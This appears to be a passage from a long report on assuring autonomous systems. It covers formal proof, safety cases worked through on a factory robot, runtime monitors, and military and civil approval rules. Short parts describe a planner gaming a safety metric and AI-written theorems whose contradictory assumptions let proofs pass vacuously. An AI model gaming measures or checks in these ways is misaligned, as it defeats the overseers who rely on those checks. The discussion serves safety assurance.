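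DARPA's later Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, which is easier to analyse. PROVERS, another later DARPA programme, aims to make proof tools usable by software engineers who do not specialise in them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want checks during operation, although their certificate comes first. They suggest monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over, and letting an approval expire unless the verifier renews it. The plant could approve its robot for three months at a time and require new measurements of walking speeds and floor conditions before each renewal. Shorter periods also make the proof easier because it has to cover less time.

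### The 2026 roadmap

Farrell and colleagues do not propose one universal guarantee. Their roadmap came out of a 2024 workshop of 30 people, mostly specialists in formal methods and software agents, and it expects progress to be slow:

| Period | What the field should deliver |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Shared test cases, terminology and scoring methods; templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts that capture uncertainty; monitors generated from specifications; reusable safety arguments; tools that work together |
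| After 20 years | Systems that verify themselves in operation; broad acceptance by regulators; certified combinations of learning and reasoning |

If this timetable is roughly right, officials will spend the next two decades approving autonomous systems without a general foundation. Proof and monitoring tools may arrive sooner than the timetable suggests, because AI has improved quickly since the workshop. Better AI is less likely to speed up agreement on terminology or regulators' acceptance of new evidence. The roadmap also emphasizes verifying vision.

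### Agency as a basic concept of computing

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that computing lacks a basic concept for systems that decide what to do as they go along. Operating systems are organised around the process, which executes a program, whereas an agent pursues a goal. Foster describes an agent by four parts: a goal (G), a policy generator (Π) that works out courses of action, a memory (M), and an interface (E) through which the agent acts and observes. The plant's office agent fits this description, but the inspection robot probably does not, because an engineer fixed its five plans in advance.

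Foster defines a safety envelope as a set of states, S_safe, that the agent must never leave. The agent satisfies it if

every state reachable under any policy that Π may generate is in S_safe.

For a language model, "any policy" could include almost any sequence of tool calls. Foster therefore expects that a direct proof may be intractable or uninformative. He recommends enforcing important limits outside the generator, in a small trusted mechanism that engineers can verify. Runtime assurance uses the same idea, and here too the safe set must exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable.

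Foster's paper gives, as one example of a checkable property, that an agent never holds two conflicting commitments, but it does not define "commitment". Checking this property would require a record of when each commitment begins, what fulfils it, and which others it rules out. Suppose the office agent promises one technician that a pump will run on Friday and tells another that it will be shut down that day for repair. Software can detect the conflict if both promises are calendar entries, but not reliably if they are sentences in two emails.

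The paper's main open problem is what must carry over when one agent delegates work to another. If the office agent may spend €500 and passes that permission to three helpers, they could spend €1,500 in total unless the software makes them share the limit. The same question arises for deadlines, responsibility and the right to withdraw a permission. Foster acknowledges that the necessary mechanisms exist separately but that nobody has yet integrated them around a policy generator.

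This approach needs a much smaller model than Guaranteed Safe AI does when the limit concerns something the software controls directly, such as money spent or commands sent. It also guarantees less, because an agent can stay within its budget and permissions and still order the wrong pump.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

A serious objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that somebody thought to include. If the plant's engineers never considered that workers might ride scooters down the aisle, the model will assign no probability to that possibility.

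They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system could succeed at one harmful plan without being able to predict every side effect, and its knowledge might be in a form that no auditor could read. Many accidents also involve machines with no such abilities.

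Proponents' best reply is that every method of judging safety relies on assumptions about the world, and stating them in a world model lets a regulator dispute them. Those assumptions may still not be good enough. But developers who rely on a clean test record also assume that next year will resemble last year, and they often don't say so.

### Harm, hardware and attackers

Another objection is that nobody can fully specify harm. Engineers can specify something measurable instead, but a system that plans well may satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose. Suppose the plant rewards a route planner for reducing contacts between robots and workers. The planner might park robots across an aisle so that workers detour past hot pipes. Contacts would fall, but burns would increase. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that specifications are hard to learn from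 people's behaviour, because different preferences can explain the same data.

One proposal is to state safety for the whole system when its parts are hard to define, as when the robot's scanner keeps it at a distance from everything. Another is to set conditions that are stricter than necessary, such as never moving while anyone is in the aisle. Such a rule is easier to state than a definition of harm, but it means the plant misses some inspections.

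Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as described. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. In some memory chips, reading one row very rapidly can change data in the next row, although no instruction wrote to it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving properties of the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and processors that reveal tampering and erase their secret keys. This would block many attacks, but the proofs would depend on a model of the hardware's physics, and an attacker could look for physical effects that the model omits. ARIA's plan to have a separate team attack its verified software is sensible because the team may find something that the stated assumptions left out.

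The most convincing reply to all these objections is to seek guarantees only for simpler tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues list some that need no elaborate specification or model, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. An official could check what such a guarantee covers. The synthesiser's guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from its list, but that limit would be clear to everyone. With this restriction, the general foundation becomes a shared set of methods and tools, and each new role still needs its own model and specification.

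### When AI writes the proofs

One reason developers have tried to prove so little about their software is that proofs take so much work. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the software's size. AI systems can now write proofs in a formal language, and a program called a kernel checks every step. The kernel can be a few hundred lines long, so people can trust the result without trusting the AI or understanding the proof. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview that this also makes training harder to cheat, because a proof must cover every case, whereas a program can be written to pass particular tests.

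It is still uncertain how much this will reduce costs. Ammann cites an AI system that rebuilt a 16,000-line program, work that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but this example shows skill at programming more than at proof. ARIA's new projects should provide more direct evidence.

Even if proofs took no effort, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Suppose that verifying the inspection robot's braking software takes 20 weeks, 15 for the proof and 5 for deciding what to prove. If AI cuts the proof work by 99%, the total falls to a little over 5 weeks, and further progress in proof could save less than one more working day. Ammann likewise expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

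Proofs that take little effort to produce can help with part of that audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the robot's braking requirement, the AI could produce the run in which the robot taps the brake and drives on. But if both candidates define "near" by the scanner's reading, the comparison will not reveal that the scanner misses people lying on the floor.

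Making proofs easy to produce also creates a new risk if the AI writes the theorem as well. The kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If those assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring the robot to be moving and standing still at once, every conclusion follows, including that the robot never hits anyone. An official should ask for at least one realistic run that satisfies all the assumptions, and for evidence that the proof applies to the installed software.

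The balance therefore changes most where the right theorem is fairly easy to state but the proof has been too expensive, as with firewalls, operating systems and the code that connects the robot's scanner to its brake. If costs fall as ARIA hopes, an official could reasonably start requiring proofs for such code, although the plant would still have to measure how fast its workers walk.

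## Combining the evidence into one argument

The plant's official now has a search of the robot's plans, a braking calculation, test results for the camera and a trial of the operator. None of these shows by itself that the robot will harm someone at most once in a million operating hours. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated role. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need such a case before they can enter service.

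### Claims, arguments and evidence

A case starts from a claim, such as the robot's limit on harmful contacts. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a test report or a proof to support it. The case also includes assumptions, which readers are asked to accept without support. It should include counter-evidence too, meaning anything that casts doubt on a claim or on a step between claims.

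Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws these parts as shapes joined by arrows. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six basic shapes:

| Element | Shape | Example from the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The robot causes at most one harmful contact per million operating hours |
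| Strategy (how smaller goals support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Add up the rates of all the paths to a contact |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report on the scanner's tests |
| Context | Rounded box | Definition of the operational domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The hazard analysis found every path that matters |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the plant tolerates this rate |

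Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows point to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. The arrows may not form a loop, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. This rule would expose the circular contracts between the robot's camera and its navigation software.

The 2021 edition also lets an assessor attach a challenge to any shape or arrow, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Drawing an argument in GSN makes it easier to see where to disagree but, as SCSC points out, does not make the argument true.

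### What each kind of evidence contributes

| Evidence | What it establishes | Assumption it rests on | How the plant watches the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of ways the robot could hurt someone | The list is complete enough | Compare every near miss with the list |
| Model checking of the plans | No modelled order of events leads to a forbidden choice | The model includes the events that occur | Replay the robot's logs through the model |
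| Braking calculation | The robot stops in time for a worker detected 3.28 m away | Delay, braking and walking speed are as stated | Measure all three regularly |
| Camera test on labelled pictures | The average miss rate | People and lighting resemble the pictures | Label a sample of new pictures every month |
| Scanner test | How often the scanner fails to stop the robot | The tests included the plant's dirt and surfaces | Check the scanner daily against a fixed target |
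| Simulation | How the robot behaves in rare situations | The simulator is accurate and the situations are as rare as stated | Count the situations and repeat some physically |
| Operator trial | The share of wrong answers | Workload and alertness match the trial | Insert recorded scenes with known answers |
| Clean operating record | An upper limit on the rate of contacts | Nothing relevant changed during the record | Log every change to the software and the site |

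### Adding up the robot's risk

Suppose the developer reports that the camera misses one person in 10,000 and that the scanner fails one time in 1,000. The operator answers 2% of requests wrongly, and one wrong answer in ten sends the robot towards a person. The robot meets one worker an hour and makes one request every ten hours. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

| Path to a contact | Calculation per operating hour | Contacts per ten million hours |
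|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a worker and the scanner fails | 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 |
| The operator sends the robot towards a worker and the scanner fails | 1/10 × 2/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 |

The plant's limit is ten, so the case succeeds. When the scanner alone had to meet the limit, it could fail at most once in a million hours. In this argument, the robot needs the scanner only after a person has made a mistake or something else has failed, which happens about once in 3,300 hours, so a much less reliable scanner is good enough.

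Splitting the claim also makes the testing practical. By the rule for failure-free tests, supporting the camera figure takes about 30,000 meetings without a miss, which 100 robots would have in under two weeks, and supporting the scanner figure takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Testing the whole robot for contacts takes 3.0 million hours. The reduction in testing comes from multiplying the camera and scanner figures, which is valid only if their failures are independent, and neither test checks for independence.

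Confidence is harder to combine than failure rates. If the developer establishes each of the four limits with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 20%. Some researchers propose formulas that calculate confidence for a whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer one worked example with a plausible answer. An official who reads that a case has "93% confidence" should therefore ask what would have lowered the figure.

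### An assessor looks for a shared cause

An assessor looks for ways the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is correct. For the robot, the obvious step to check is the multiplication of the two sensors' failure probabilities, which assumes that the camera and the scanner fail independently. Dust might make both fail at once, since it hides the worker from the camera and can also scatter the scanner's laser. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

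SCSC warns that it is all too easy to challenge a sound piece of evidence when the fault lies in how it is used. The camera and scanner reports may both be accurate here. The assessor should attach the challenge to the strategy of multiplying their results.

Suppose 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner:

| Path to a contact | Contacts per million hours |
|---|---|
| One cause defeats both the camera and the scanner (1/10,000 × 5%) | 5.0 |
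| The camera misses a worker and the scanner fails separately | 0.1 |
| The operator sends the robot towards a worker and the scanner fails | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.3 |

The case now fails by a wide margin. A fleet of 100 robots would harm somebody about every 11 weeks, while the tolerated rate is once every 14 months. A scanner ten times as reliable in clean air would only lower the total to 5.0. The case succeeds only if shared causes account for no more than about 0.7% of the camera's misses.

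The operator's path may have the same weakness, because the operator judges a picture from the same dusty camera. If dust made the scanner fail 1% of the times a wrong answer sent the robot towards someone, that alone would add two contacts per million hours.

### The test or redesign that would settle it

Measuring the shared proportion in service would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.7%, the plant would need about 430 camera misses, with the scanner working every time. At one miss per 10,000 hours, that would take 4.3 million hours, longer than the whole-robot test the argument was meant to avoid.

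Engineers can instead park the robot in front of a dummy and increase the dust until the camera misses the dummy. If the scanner still measures the distance correctly in the thickest dust the plant produces, dust is not a shared cause. If the scanner fails at about the same density as the camera, the engineers need records of how often the aisles get that dusty. They would have to repeat the test for steam, glare and anything else on the assessor's list. The mine-inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe included a similar search for shared causes, called dependent failure analysis.

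A redesign may be easier to justify than the original robot. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that cannot detect translucent walls, where the remedy is to add a different type of sensor. The plant could add a radar. If the 5% is right, the radar has to catch 86% of the people whom the camera and scanner both miss, and 20 staged trials without a failure would support that with 95% confidence. The trials would have to include every important cause of both sensors missing a person, not just dust.

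The other option is to exclude heavy dust from the operational domain and make the robot stop when it meets any, which requires the robot to detect the dust in time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using a substitute measurement where a machine cannot sense a boundary directly, as when a car treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. They also advise leaving a margin, because sensors are noisy and slow, and preventing the machine from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside". The robot could check how clearly its scanner detects a reflector on the wall, stop well before the signal becomes unreliable, and stay stopped for several minutes.

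### UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS

Developers can base the structure of their case on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that work without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built on claims and uses road vehicles as its main example. The third edition added autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

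UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts, which are topics the case should cover. Philip Koopman, who helped develop the standard, told Underwriters Laboratories that this approach leaves room for a technology that is changing quickly. But a developer can work through every prompt and still miss a danger specific to its own product. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* therefore describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to extend the lists.

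SACE, from the University of York, is closer to a procedure. It has eight stages:

1. Define what the system does autonomously, and where.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine.
3. Write a concept of safe operation that deals with those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
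6. Find and manage the failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Show that the system remains safe enough if it leaves its operational domain.
8. Verify the system.

Each stage has a GSN template for its part of the argument. SACE also assumes that engineers look for common-cause failures at every level of the design. It gives useful advice on how much detail a domain description needs. For instance, a description that lists "doors" without their material would miss the problem that some laser scanners cannot detect glass doors. But SACE takes the tolerable level of risk as given, and it does not cover several autonomous systems working together.

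AMLAS, also from York, deals with a single component that learns from examples, such as the robot's camera software. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Engineers establish what the component does within the whole system, write requirements for it, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the real machine. In the paper's example of software that reads road signs, mistaking a 60 mph sign for a 30 mph one and missing a stop sign are different dangers, so a single accuracy figure would not be enough. AMLAS is mainly for conventional classifiers, so the plant could not rely on it for the office agent.

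SACE would probably lead the plant's engineers to ask about dust, but they would still have to measure the 5% themselves. Developers can also combine methods. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) does this for driverless vehicles because, it argues, older automotive standards are not enough for highly automated driving.

### Whether such cases make systems safer

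In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. Its safety case had missed the key dangers, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

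Nancy Leveson, who co-developed STPA, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. For example, the robot's developer could spend a year testing the scanner more and more thoroughly in clean air. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concludes from earlier research that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

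The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of opposing them. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why civil aircraft assessors, who work under a different system, do not suffer badly from the same bias. A later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author sees no systematic bias in the assessors. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. Even if they are right, they show only that safety cases are no worse than the alternative in this respect.

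Nobody has good data on whether safety cases improve safety. Habli and two colleagues, all of whom helped to write SACE, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues take confirmation bias seriously but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that developers write the case only once the system is finished. They also name a credible alternative, which is to follow detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry.

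In defence of safety cases, they note that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, because hardly anyone will pay to develop the same system twice to compare methods. A smaller experiment seems feasible. Researchers could plant known faults in the evidence for a system, give that evidence to some assessors as a structured case and to others as ordinary reports, and count the faults each group finds. This would test the claim that safety cases make weak arguments easier to spot, though it would not show whether they prevent accidents.

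Until someone has done this, the argument for assurance cases rests mostly on common sense. Writing down the multiplication gives an assessor something specific to challenge, and the dust might easily go unnoticed in separate reports on the camera and the scanner. But this helps only if somebody independent has the time and the incentive to challenge it. SCSC recommends such adversarial review. The official should ask to see the challenges and what changed because of them, since a review in which no challenge succeeded was probably not very thorough.

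### When to reopen the case

SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the plant needs its own procedure for changes in service. Suppose the plant makes the robot stop in dust, and that this removes practically all the shared failures. The total returns to three contacts per ten million hours, and each figure could get worse by a certain amount before the robot reached its limit:

| Figure | Value in the case | Value at which the robot reaches its limit, if the others stay the same |
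|---|---|---|
| People the camera misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Scanner failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Wrong answers from the operator | 2% | 9% |
| Camera misses with a cause that also defeats the scanner | About 0% | 0.7% |

The plant should reopen the case well before any figure reaches its limit, because several may change together. If the error rates of the camera, the scanner and the operator all double, the total quadruples to 1.2 per million hours, even though each rate is still within its own limit.

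Other events call for a review even if the figures look unchanged: new software or sensors, a night shift, a different floor, an operator who takes on more robots, or a near miss that the hazard analysis did not foresee. The GSN diagram helps limit the work by showing which parts of the argument are affected. For example, a night shift contradicts the assumption about lighting, so engineers can follow the arrows up from the camera tests to the total and recalculate it without redoing the braking calculation.

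The plant can detect some of these changes from the robot's own logs. The robot can record a camera miss whenever the scanner brakes for a worker the camera has not reported. A fleet of 100 would normally record one about every four days, so two a day would be a clear warning. But the logs will not record a worker whom both sensors missed, and the rate of these joint misses has the least room to increase. To find those cases, the plant needs a separate source, such as fixed cameras in the aisles or reports from workers when a robot comes too close.

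## Who approves, and under which rules

The plant's owner can largely decide what evidence about the robot is good enough, within workplace safety law. Aircraft makers, carmakers and armed forces have less freedom, because published rules determine who approves a system and what the developer has to show. Most of these rules call for tests, reviews and human oversight. Few mention formal proof, and those that do usually accept it in place of some testing.

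### Software in aircraft

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. It has five levels, A to E, based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. These include tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and showing by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

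A supplement called DO-333 lets developers meet some of these objectives by proof. They must justify every assumption and show that their method never reports a false property as true. They still have to run tests on the real computer.

Neural networks fit DO-178C badly, since no single weight implements any particular requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill this gap. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, so an applicant should check whether regulators have accepted a published version before relying on it. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and includes formal methods among the possible evidence. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications.

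The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI recommends starting with low-risk uses. It also separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. The distinction is sensible because an official can examine a fixed network, but one that keeps learning may soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. After prompting the driver to take over, such a car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. That is much longer than the 3 seconds the Uber operator took on her one prompted takeover. Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept and track and road tests, but not formal proof.

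A broader UN regulation for automated driving was on the agenda for adoption in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, tests, monitoring in service, and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. This resembles the combined argument for the inspection robot, and someone likewise needs to challenge it.

Countries differ in who approves self-driving vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves the driving software beforehand. States such as California issue separate permits for testing with a driver,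 testing without one, and public service.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The evidence on supervision gives little reason to expect a warning about this bias in the manual to help much, so an official could instead ask how many wrong suggestions the operators rejected in a trial.

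A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to the laws on those products.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but all tanks of one model do not.

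Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgement beforehand, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. When the directive came out, a Pentagon official said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, twice:

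| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Developers have demonstrated it, including the training and the controls |
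| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correction | The design limits the chance and effects of failure | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors changes in its use and surroundings |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Legal review |

The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask the operator. Engineers could prove that a weapon with accurate position and time data meets much of this requirement, but they could not prove that it recognises a tank.

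The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so somebody has to choose that level for each weapon. The official should insist on a number, because that number determines how many trials without a failure are enough.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised systems that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks and engage objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to qualify, although the 2003 losses showed that supervision can fail under those conditions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still meet the separate requirement for rigorous testing.

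A weapon needs new reviews if its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are.

### The order to revise the directive

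On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the policy every year. On 13 August, the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense now also uses) still listed the 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its official list of directives. Anyone preparing a weapon for review should therefore check which version is in force.

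The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and calls for standard methods within 120 days. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is demanding because a test programme normally covers the intended conditions.

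US Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days would be enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident. The Pentagon could answer these concerns with evidence by publishing its analysis.

Others want the revision to change the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the present definitions. The wording matters because a weapon can avoid senior review if an operator selects its targets. If the operator accepts every suggestion from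 the software, as one of the plant's two hypothetical operators did, the software has in effect made the selection.

### AI that starts actions under human monitoring

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but a new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

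A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But the official did not specify which decisions are critical.

Human monitoring would put the person on the loop. The doctrine justifies this change by the need for speed, but monitoring is least reliable when events move quickly. An official who receives such a proposal should ask how many seconds the supervisor will have to take over, and should request results from takeover trials that allowed the same amount of time. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

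### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. It fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. The Bloomberg report in June still described Anthropic as providing tools to the classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

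The June memorandum addresses the same kind of dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interprets this as targeting AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

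The government reasonably argues that a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a battle. Removing the supplier's veto does not refute Anthropic's separate claim about reliability. The developer may know better than anyone where a model fails, so an official should still obtain the developer's test results and objections in writing, even if the developer cannot veto the model's use.

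### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets rules for dependable AI in *JSP 936* (2024). Project teams must manage safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. British policy requires human involvement appropriate to the context. Like the American wording, this leaves much to the person who judges the context.

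No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

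About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Until at least 2028, officials will probably have to judge these weapons by national policy and the general law of war.

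### Where formal proof counts

| Rules | Formal proof |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria for computer security, highest level | Required for the design |
| IEC 61508, for a plant's protective electronics | Recommended at levels 2 and 3, highly recommended at level 4 |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Accepted as one kind of evidence |
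| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not required |
| AI Act, human oversight | Not mentioned |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not mentioned |
| June 2026 memorandum | Not mentioned |

The rules cover proof in most detail where engineers can write precise specifications, as for a door lock or a flight computer. A weapons developer may still offer a proof as part of verification, but the approving official has no standard for judging it and would need to borrow one. DO-333 would be a good choice because it requires developers to justify their assumptions.

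### Three positions

**One approach is to field the system on test evidence and improve it in use.** Hegseth said in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Soldiers may die while an official waits for more evidence. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard wants field reports to go straight to engineers, so that "rapid improvements are made, and systems are re-fielded". He says the commander remains responsible throughout.

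Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to have "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and ARIA's original gatekeeper would have rejected any proposal without a proof. A more modest version would require proof only for the parts that prevent the worst outcomes, such as a robot's brake or the software that keeps a weapon inside its permitted area, and would rely on tests for the rest.

Some proposals would rule out certain roles whatever the proof. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the others.

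### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute over how quickly to field autonomous systems is about facts. Suppose a gun that shoots down drones would save one soldier in every 50 engagements, and each mistaken engagement would kill one bystander. After 100 realistic trials without a mistake, the official can rule out only error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence, so the gun could still kill more people than it saves. After 300 trials without a mistake, the limit falls to about 1%, half the rate at which the gun saves soldiers. People who want to field the gun quickly and people who want more tests could agree on this calculation and collect the missing data.

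More trials cannot settle whether a bystander's death counts the same as a soldier's. People might still disagree because the soldier, unlike the bystander, accepted some risk and benefits from the gun.

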